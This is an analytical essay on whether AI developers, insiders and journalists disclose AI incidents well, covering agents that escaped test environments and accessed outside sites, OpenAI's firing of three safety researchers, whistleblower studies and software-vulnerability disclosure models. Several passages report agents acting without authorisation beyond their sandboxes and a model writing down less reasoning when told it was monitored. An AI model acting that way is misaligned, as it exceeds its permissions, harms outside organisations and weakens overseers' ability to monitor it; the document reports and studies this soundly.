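Incident totals depend on what is counted. Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, while California's figure for OpenAI is about 80. Both may be accurate, because a count of suspicious log entries would be far larger than a count of confirmed losses of control. Rates vary just as widely. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Cross mentions, found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but it counted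 a much broader kind of misbehaviour in a different set of tests. The number of websites involved isn't settled either. On 9 September Reuters reported at least 10 more sites with traces of OpenAI's agents, and Fortune (2026) reported 12.

Some incidents may be missing from every list, including the developer's own. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this in his newsletter, thezvi, after OpenAI described models that had escaped their test environments, mostly to report that they had finished a task. Those escapes were easy to notice because the models announced them. A model that escaped for another reason might not announce it, and then nobody would find out.

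Only someone who can search the developers' records could produce a trustworthy total. California's investigators apparently got their figure from OpenAI, but it covers only that company and only what it had noticed. OpenAI accounts for five of the nine rows in the table, but outsiders have also searched harder for its agents than for any other developer's. A developer missing from the table may have had no incidents, or it may never have reviewed its old test records as Anthropic did in July.

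## Do insiders and journalists disclose too much? Their record

California's figures suggest that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public. To show that insiders and reporters make the opposite mistake, one would need cases where they released something harmful or false. OpenAI made roughly this accusation in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information.

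### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute grew out of the question of how much of an AI model's reasoning people can read. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Investigators used this record to help reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author.

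On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the story, *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, the technique makes the model process a single request many times. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but said he too was concerned about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

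OpenAI then looked for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped examine the Hugging Face attack. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

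OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went further than the researchers had admitted. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India reported that OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

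The researchers describe three different conversations. The table draws on Hindustan Times and on the researchers' posts, which The Indian Express quotes in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the other group investigating the attack | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR |
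| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access in itself, which makes Wang's dismissal harder to understand. She also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being The Information's source and said that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Greenblatt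 denies giving The Information confidential information.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. It hasn't publicly accused any of them of being The Information's source, and nobody has publicly identified that source. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, an outsider can't rule out that the stated reason was a pretext, or that the misconduct was so serious that any employer would have acted. thezvi adds that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private.

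Even if OpenAI is right, the case is weak evidence about leaks of incidents, because the suspected leak concerned a model's design, which developers have better reasons to guard. Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as an employee that autumn but withheld model architectures because it thought they were too likely to leak. The suspected leak may have done little harm, since RBC-Ukraine reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar approaches.

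Deleting the messages made the dispute harder to settle, because it gave OpenAI a reason for suspicion and destroyed evidence that might have cleared the researchers. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is believable, but an employee who discusses a company's secrets with an outside auditor has a good reason to keep a record. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. A rule requiring a recorded channel for such conversations would have protected both sides.

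Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated that post, which supports its claim that it doesn't punish criticism. But Korbak now says his former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody had said what the information was. The dismissals themselves became public through a leak, when Woo and Palazzolo broke the story for The Information, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of them.

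*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He said he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (roughly, AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) in 2027–2028, a timescale he said the company had already published. OpenAI also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document. Izmailov's side is much less well known.

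Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles the one in 2026. He and Balesni both worked on safety, each shared a document with outside researchers and said he had removed the secrets, and OpenAI published no evidence against either. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, whereas the researchers in 2026 say they received no written explanation. thezvi thinks the earlier explanation made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company had learned to explain less. But its silence in 2026 isn't strong evidence that it had a bad reason, because employers often keep personnel matters private even when they have a good reason.

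In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, as the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". None of these disputes has produced public evidence of a leak that harmed anyone outside the company.

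### What insiders have made public

Some disclosures are easier to assess because their content is public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April but didn't tell the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer data. Two people revealed the incident to the New York Times, which reported it in July 2024, according to OODA Loop's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024).

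The secret therefore stayed out of the press for about 15 months after the whole company had heard it. Suppose 300 people attended the meeting and there was an even chance that none of them would leak it in that time. If they acted independently, each had about a 0.2% chance of leaking it, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. This suggests that OpenAI's staff didn't leak readily, though one case can't establish a rate. Publication revealed the incident without giving other hackers a method.

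The New York Times report of late September 2026, republished by DT Next, mainly revealed a testing practice at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had emailed executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. The employees weren't authorized to speak publicly, and the newspaper saw their messages, so this was a leak supported by documents. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took every security concern seriously.

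In its account of the attack, OpenAI described missed alerts, but the leaked emails showed that executives had heard a general warning and put the schedule first. Constantin reports that on 31 August OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the October letter, without mentioning the warnings. The leak therefore gave Congress relevant information that the company had left out.

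The article also described security flaws that outside researchers had found, including one that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats. It explained what the flaws could reveal but not how to exploit them, and OpenAI had fixed the chat flaw before publication. The article might have drawn criminals' attention to OpenAI by reporting that, according to employees, hackers were still warning the company about unfixed weaknesses. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

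Jacob Coxon's warning was mostly opinion. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also claimed that senior staff express more fear in private than to reporters (Free Press Journal, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). That second claim is about what people say, so colleagues could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher as saying that more senior employees were more worried.

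Their agreement makes it more likely that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, but people at the same company share information and influence each other, so it doesn't show that the fears are justified. His warning will prove a false alarm if the danger turns out to be much smaller, but nobody can know that yet. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, so his warning was partly a response to an incident that was already public.

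David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI, left the company around the time of the three dismissals. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years there he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This revealed a hiring practice that outsiders could check. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". It's hard to see how the essay could have helped a criminal or a rival.

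Axios reported in November that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely. It had spoken to more than 20 people, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Some sources thought people could keep control, while others wanted to pause training. The report was mainly of opinions, though it drew on knowledge of unreleased systems.

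The table adds the Astra story and Reuters' September report on the German wiki. The last column gives the most plausible harm, because nobody has publicly shown that any of these disclosures caused harm.

| Disclosure | Confidential material? | What it mainly revealed | Most plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 hack of OpenAI | Yes | An incident | Embarrassment |
| Astra's design | Probably | A design choice and its effect on monitoring | Rivals copy the technique |
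| German wiki | In part | An incident | Unwanted attention for the site |
| Coxon's resignation | Little | An opinion | Alarm, if he is wrong |
| Ignored warnings at OpenAI | Yes | A practice | Hackers look for open flaws |
| Robinson's resignation | Little | A practice and an opinion | Very little |
| Researchers' fears | In part | Opinions | Alarm, if they are wrong |

Only two of the seven revealed an incident. A law requiring developers to report every incident would not have revealed the ignored warnings or the lack of outside safety experts, so it wouldn't replace insiders as a source.

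The absence of proven harm is weaker evidence, because a rival that copied a technique would be unlikely to admit it. But none of the seven published how an intrusion was carried out.

### Thirty whistleblowers

A few cases from two companies can't show how insiders usually behave. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines older cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about it.

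| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | 87% or more |
| Grudge among the motives | 33% or more |
| First report went to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside | 83% or more |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases in their sample and couldn't tell in three others, so the true number is between 17 and 20.

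At least 26 of the 30 people had a moral motive and at least 10 had a grudge, so at least six had both. Sagar worried about leakers whose motives outsiders can't judge. In these cases, people with grudges still exposed real wrongdoing.

The shift towards outsiders also suggests that many leaks begin as internal complaints. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but most of those later went outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The two OpenAI employees whose emails reached the New York Times also reported internally before going outside.

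The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. Lists of notable whistleblowers are unlikely to include an employee who misread a spreadsheet and wrongly accused her manager of fraud. The study therefore can't show how often insiders are wrong, which seriously limits its use for judging over-disclosure.

Selecting famous cases also distorts the figure for anonymity, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. If half of all whistleblowers stayed anonymous, and named ones were six and a half times as likely to become famous, about 13% of famous cases would be anonymous. The sample is also small. Even without bias, 4 anonymous cases among 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 4% to 31%. The retaliation figure may be biased in a similar way, since a dismissal makes a better story than a quiet correction, but its direction agrees with other studies of whistleblowers.

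Two of the four people who sought anonymity later lost it. This matters at an AI developer because only a few people there may know about an incident.

### Would protection and rewards bring false reports?

The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), awards whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to, so its record gives some idea of what happens when reporting pays. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. The other tips weren't all false. Many were too vague to use or led to penalties too small to qualify, and awards often relate to tips from earlier years. The volume is still a burden, because if the programme has 30 to 50 staff, as critics say, each would have to handle between 500 and 830 tips a year.

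Yehonatan Givati's 2016 model, which Beri and Baker discuss, explains why the number of false reports matters less than their chance of success. Suppose a developer gains 3 by hiding an incident that the law requires it to report, and the fine is 10. If it hides the incident, an insider's report leads to a fine with probability a. If it obeys the law, a false report leads to a fine with probability b. Obeying is the better choice only if

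(a − b) × 10 > 3

The following numbers are invented.

| | a | b | (a − b) × 10 | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | Hides the incident |
| Rewards and careful screening | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | Reports it |
| Rewards and poor screening | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | Hides it |

Rewards help in the second row because true reports succeed much more often than false ones. In the third row, the developer runs a high risk of a fine whatever it does, so it has little reason to give up the 3.

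Givati found that the best reward is larger when the wrongdoer gains more and when the whistleblower has more to lose by reporting. Both the gains and the losses are large in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the fines are high. The reward must stay below the fine, or an insider and her employer could break the law together, have her report it, and share what is left of the reward after paying the fine.

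California's law doesn't reward insiders with part of the fine. Even if it gave them 30% of the maximum fine of $1 million, they would receive $300,000, about what an Anthropic engineer receives in shares in a year. Few people would invent an incident for that if it might end their career.

Protecting employees who report wrongdoing can also attract false reports, even without payment, because an employee who expects dismissal might file a report to make herself harder to dismiss. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who chose whether to investigate. When employees could gain protection just by claiming to believe there was wrongdoing, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made investigating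 less worthwhile for prosecutors, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts for protection reduced the problem.

An invented example shows how more reports can lead to fewer detections. A prosecutor finds investigating worthwhile only if at least two thirds of reports are true.

| | True reports | False reports | Share true | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5 | 1 | 83% | 5 |
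| Protection for a claimed belief | 14 | 14 | 50% | 0 |
| Protection that requires facts | 10 | 3 | 77% | 10 |

This is the best evidence for caution about broad protection, since the main American proposals would protect employees based on what they reasonably believe. But the word "reasonably" excludes some of the claims that participants could make without penalty. Many AI incidents also leave logs, which makes them easier to check than a fraud that depends on an unrecorded agreement between two executives. Predictions of catastrophe and complaints about a careless culture are much harder to screen.

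Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed in 2009 that the best policy also depends on why people report. An engineer who acts from conscience mostly reports serious dangers, so her report suggests that the danger is serious. An engineer who wants to punish her manager may report a trivial breach just as readily, and an office that pursued every report equally hard would help her do it. Officials usually don't know which motive an engineer has, and Beri and Baker's cases suggest that she may have both.

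### Press false alarms

The most famous false alarms about AI didn't come from leaks. In June 2017 Facebook's researchers published a paper about chatbots that bargained over hats, balls and books. The training didn't reward the bots for using proper English, so they drifted into repetitive phrases when they practised on each other. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. By late July, news sites were reporting, often with a hint of panic, that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly objected on 31 July, about ten days after the shutdown story began to spread.

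In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because he kept it from destroying its targets. The society included this in an online summary on 26 May, and it became worldwide news on 1 June. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. On 2 June, a week after the summary and a day after the headlines, the society added a statement from Hamilton, who said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

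The Information was right that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Pachocki called its story confused but didn't deny the main claim. Two days later, OpenAI launched Astra with a safety document in which it admitted that people's ability to monitor the model's chain of thought had fallen substantially, as Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reported. In one test, telling the model that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write less of it down. The cause is still in dispute, because OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often but that the company didn't intend this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

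| Story | Original source | What was wrong | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots (2017) | A published research paper | Nobody shut them down out of fear | About ten days |
| US Air Force drone (2023) | A conference talk | The Air Force says no simulation took place | A week, or a day from the headlines |
| Astra's reasoning (2026) | Probably a leak | Possibly the cause, but not the effect | OpenAI confirmed the effect within two days |

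Facebook and the Air Force knew the facts and had a reason to correct the stories at once, which is how the contest between opposed parties should work. But readers could not have known that Pachocki's "confused" would turn out to be much less reliable than their denials, and nobody outside the Air Force has checked its denial. If an organisation denies awkward stories whether or not they are true, readers will eventually have no reason to believe even its honest denials.

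Journalists can also introduce errors when they retell a story. According to Infobae's article, Pachocki called the Astra finding potentially the worst development yet for AI safety, then dismissed the same report as confused. The first remark sounds more like something one of OpenAI's critics would say, so the article probably credits it to the wrong person.

A true finding reported without its context is harder to correct than an invented one. The "blackmail" headlines about Claude in 2025 described a real test result but often left out how artificial the test was. Something similar happened in February 2026, when a clip of Anthropic's UK policy chief discussing the model's extreme reactions in tests drew 3.7 million views. The event's host had summed up those reactions as the model being "ready to kill someone". Anthropic had published both results itself, so it could not deny them. It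 could only explain the test conditions, which are hard to fit into a headline.

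## Does disclosure or silence do more harm to third parties?

A misleading headline about a test does most readers little harm, but publishing an incident or keeping it quiet can do much more harm to the people directly affected. AI incidents are too recent to show which does more harm, but researchers have studied the same choice in software for more than twenty years.

### Ninety days to repair

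Someone who finds a weakness in a widely used program can publish it immediately, which informs both customers and criminals. She can instead tell only the company that makes the program, but the company may delay the repair while criminals find the weakness on their own. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which she tells the company first and usually publishes after a deadline, whether or not the repair is ready.

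The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to vendors, normally gives vendors 45 days before publishing a weakness. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, set the best-known deadline, 90 days. If the vendor releases a repair in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that customers can install it. If criminals are already using the weakness, the vendor gets only seven days. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a weakness and when the deadline would expire, while withholding the technical details until later.

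Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, call 90 days with a possible 30-day extension the industry norm for disclosure. They write that the practice works only if criminals don't already know the weakness, the vendor can repair it before somebody else finds it, and customers install the repair before criminals can work out the weakness from it.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) is the standard analysis of disclosure deadlines. In its model, a planner acting for the public decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society overall, because its customers bear most of the losses. A deadline makes the vendor work faster, but publishing the vulnerability before the patch is ready exposes those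 customers to attack.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. While the weakness is secret, customers lose 1 a day to the few criminals who have found it. Once it is public, they lose 4 a day until the vendor repairs it. Finishing the repair in t days costs the vendor 900/t, so haste is expensive, and the vendor also loses sales worth a sixteenth of its customers' losses. With no deadline, it minimises

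900/t + t/16

and releases the repair on day 120. The cost to vendor and customers together, 900/t + t, would be lowest on day 30. Publication quadruples the customers' losses and so the vendor's lost sales, which makes day 60 its best choice if the weakness is already public.

| Deadline | Vendor repairs on | Days public without a repair | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | 127.5 |
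| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | 75 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 30 | 165 |
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | 60 | 255 |

The best deadline is 60 days, because that is the shortest one the vendor will meet. A 30-day deadline is worse than none, because the vendor misses it and customers spend a month exposed. So whoever sets the deadline has to know roughly how fast the vendor can work, but the vendor has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

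Arora and colleagues also consider customers who can protect themselves without a repair, for example by switching off a feature. Such measures usually make a shorter period of secrecy better, but they can raise the total cost because attackers may concentrate on the customers who can't protect themselves. If a newspaper warned everyone who used the payroll company's software, a bank with its own security staff would probably act that afternoon, but a bakery might not.

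In the payroll case, unlike in the model, the AI developer knows about the weakness but the payroll company or its software supplier has to repair it. A deadline can't hurry someone who hasn't heard about the problem, so any period of secrecy should begin with notice to whoever can fix it.

### How much publication and notice have helped

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested whether vendors release patches sooner when a weakness is made public. They used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a public source of information on weaknesses. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one once the weakness was public. If a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about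 40. Vendors also patched severe weaknesses faster.

That is a large effect, though weaknesses that become public early may differ from the others in ways the records don't capture. Faster repairs also don't necessarily make software safer overall. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2005 article by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing weaknesses substantially improves software quality.

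The harm from publication is measurable too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied how often attackers targeted particular software weaknesses before and after publication and repair. When a vendor repaired a weakness that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can learn from a repair, so even a well-run disclosure exposes customers who are slow to install the repair.

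The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a severe example. In March, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, reportedly obtained from the National Security Agency. In May, criminals used the tool in a program that spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, and estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

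The leak harmed patients who had no part in any dispute over American secrets. But silence also contributed, because the agency had reportedly used the weakness for over five years before telling Microsoft. The attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch, and Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for the software sector to deal with a known weakness. Waiting until a patch exists is therefore not enough, because customers also need time to install it.

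People whose data has been taken can't repair anything, but if they are notified they can watch their accounts. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to notify the people affected. From complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, presented in 2008 with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

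If 100 of the four thousand people in the payroll case would otherwise have had their identities stolen, a reduction of that size would spare about six. This is a modest benefit for a measure that requires a few thousand letters. The estimated reduction may be too low, because a letter about a breach can lead people to notice and report thefts they would have missed. The estimate covers everything the laws changed, including companies' security, so it doesn't isolate the value of one prompt letter.

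### When attackers can search cheaply

Keeping a weakness secret protects users only if hackers would not find it on their own. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models vendors who release updates, users who decide whether installing them is worth the effort, and a hacker who can learn about a weakness from the update. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown weaknesses. Otherwise, the update might reveal a weakness he would never have found. When searching is easy, he will attack anyway, and the update at least protects those who install it.

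AI is making it easier to search for weaknesses. In the earlier example, suppose that criminals with AI tools find so many secret weaknesses that customers lose 3 a day before publication instead of 1. The total loss from keeping the weakness secret until the repair rises from 127.5 to about 221, while the loss from immediate publication stays at 255. The advantage of silence shrinks from 127.5 to about 34.

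If customers can also protect themselves once they know, and their losses after publication are only 2 a day, immediate publication causes losses of about 180 and is better than silence. The vendor takes longer, 85 days instead of 69, because publication now puts less pressure on it than secrecy does. The case for publishing early therefore depends on how well customers can protect themselves as well as on what criminals already know.

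Landolt and colleagues ask what an AI developer should do with a new model that is good at finding and repairing weaknesses. The developer can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can get it. They model what follows as a race. Defenders have to find a weakness, then write, test and release a repair, which customers take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the weakness and prepare an attack, and they can also learn from a released repair.

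How fast a side completes each step depends on which AI model it has. The table below converts their estimates into average times for a single weakness. It leaves out the possibility that attackers wait for a repair and learn from it.

| AI models in use | Defenders release a repair after | Attackers are ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o (2024) | 35 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
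| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

On these estimates, defenders used to have a slight advantage over attackers, but they are now at a disadvantage when both sides have the newest AI model. Giving defenders a head start with it restores their advantage. In the full model, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and defenders' losses hardly change. Giving the newer AI model only to defenders cuts their losses by more than a quarter. Withholding it from everyone gives neither side an advantage.

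Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview, giving selected partners early access. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 weaknesses in Firefox before the model's public release.

The finding that a head start is best is more believable than the recommended length. Five AI-generated "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the speeds by converting test scores into weekly chances of success. When those estimates were varied, a head start was still the best choice in 80–95% of trials. The recommended length for Mythos Preview was about 12 weeks with one weakness and 24 with two, but it depends on a cost of delay that the researchers chose because they had no data on it. The model also assumes that the developer cares about defenders' losses as well as its own costs. A developer that cared less about those losses would choose a shorter head start, or none.

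Their model concerns the release of AI systems, but the technical method of an intrusion also helps whoever gets it first. A developer can give the payroll company and its software supplier a head start by sending them the method privately. They get no head start if an insider posts it online. Even with early access, the payroll company would still depend on its supplier, because early access to an AI model or a method protects customers only after the supplier has released a fix and the customers have installed it.

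Secrecy can also change who looks for weaknesses. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose between examining an open system and a closed one, which is harder to examine. Honest hackers report what they find, while criminals exploit it. Both groups have the same range of skill, but criminals usually gain more from a discovery.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that examining the closed system costs 3 and examining the open one costs nothing, and that finding a weakness is worth 10 to a criminal and 4 to an honest hacker. Fewer people examine the closed system, so each has a 50% chance of finding its weakness first, compared with 10% for the open one. The criminal picks the closed system because he expects to gain 2 from it (10 × 0.5 − 3) and only 1 from the open one. The honest hacker picks the open system, where he expects to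 gain 0.4, because he would lose 1 on the closed one.

Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to find a weakness first in a closed system than in an open one, and honest hackers are more likely to find it first in an open one. The number needed isn't unrealistic, because when five hackers are expected to try a system, the chance that none does is below 1%. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost. It also covers only who finds a weakness first, not the damage that follows.

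This is a good argument against developers hiding how their safeguards work or threatening the researchers who test them. It doesn't support publishing a known weakness before anyone has repaired it, because the model ends once somebody finds one. Park and Park discuss AI only briefly. They note that repairs are falling behind discoveries, which could discourage honest hackers from searching for weaknesses that nobody will fix. That would strengthen their conclusion. But if AI made closed systems nearly as easy to examine as open ones, the difference behind their result would shrink, because secrecy would do less to repel honest hackers and less to keep criminals out.

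### What earlier notice could have done for OpenAI's victims

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access tied to its systems, according to Geo News (2026). It added that a notice did not always mean that anyone had accessed confidential information, so the number of organisations harmed could be much smaller. The figure also does not show how long each organisation waited to be notified, which is needed to judge the harm from silence.

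An organisation that hears about an intrusion can change any passwords the agent took, close the route it used and find out which files it opened. This gets harder with time because many organisations delete their logs after a few months. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. If an agency in that position kept its logs for 90 days, it would still have had about a month to save the relevant ones when OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, and six days when OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September. Those logs would have been gone by the time Services Australia asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

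An AI agent that strays out of a test usually does less harm than a criminal intruder, because it isn't trying to sell the bank details it sees. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, so earlier notice might have made no difference to any patient in Australia. The greater danger is that others could exploit the weakness while it stays open. If criminals had a 1% chance each day of finding it, they would have had a 23% chance of finding it in the 26 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

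Silence did less harm to the German programming wiki, but the harm was easier to see, because the operator would have known whom to ask to stop the agents if OpenAI had sent an email. A warning about the May attack on RubyGems would have given users a reason to change their credentials. In all these cases, a warning could have helped the people affected without a newspaper printing the method.

### Have leaks about AI incidents hurt anyone?

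There is little evidence on whether disclosure harms third parties. Nobody has publicly shown that either of the two leaks discussed earlier, about the 2023 hack of OpenAI and about the German wiki, injured a third party. Even if both were harmless, two cases are too few to show that harmful leaks are rare. The true share of harmful leaks could be as high as 78%, and two harmless leaks would still occur about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

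Harm from a leak can also be hard to trace. A company that loses clients after a story might not know why they left. The wiki's operator may have had unwelcome visitors after Reuters published its report, and nobody would have recorded those visits as harm.

The two leaks were also relatively safe because neither included a usable method. WannaCry shows what can happen when a leak includes one. A single leaked method could do more damage than a hundred late emails, so the fact that no disaster has happened so far is weak evidence that AI leaks are harmless. It is somewhat better evidence that reporters can reveal an incident without publishing the dangerous part.

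The record of software incidents supports the same conclusion. In most of these cases, silence about the event harms third parties more than disclosure does, because they can't respond to something they don't know about. Until customers have installed a fix, publishing the method of attack usually does more harm than withholding it. The exception is when criminals already know the weakness, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims ignorant.

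### Making both sides take third parties into account

Developers could avoid much of the harm from silence by contacting affected organisations before finishing their own investigation. The first notice needs only the time of the intrusion, the system involved and the name of someone to call. It also has to reach a person. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to a public inbox, and a phone call to the agency's security staff might have saved most of the 12 days that followed.

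Reporters can do the same. A journalist who hears about the payroll break-in could call the payroll company before publishing. The call would warn the people who most need to know and might produce a second source with its own logs. The company could also say which details would help an attacker. It might object to details that are only embarrassing, but it has a much stronger reason than the developer to identify the dangerous ones correctly.

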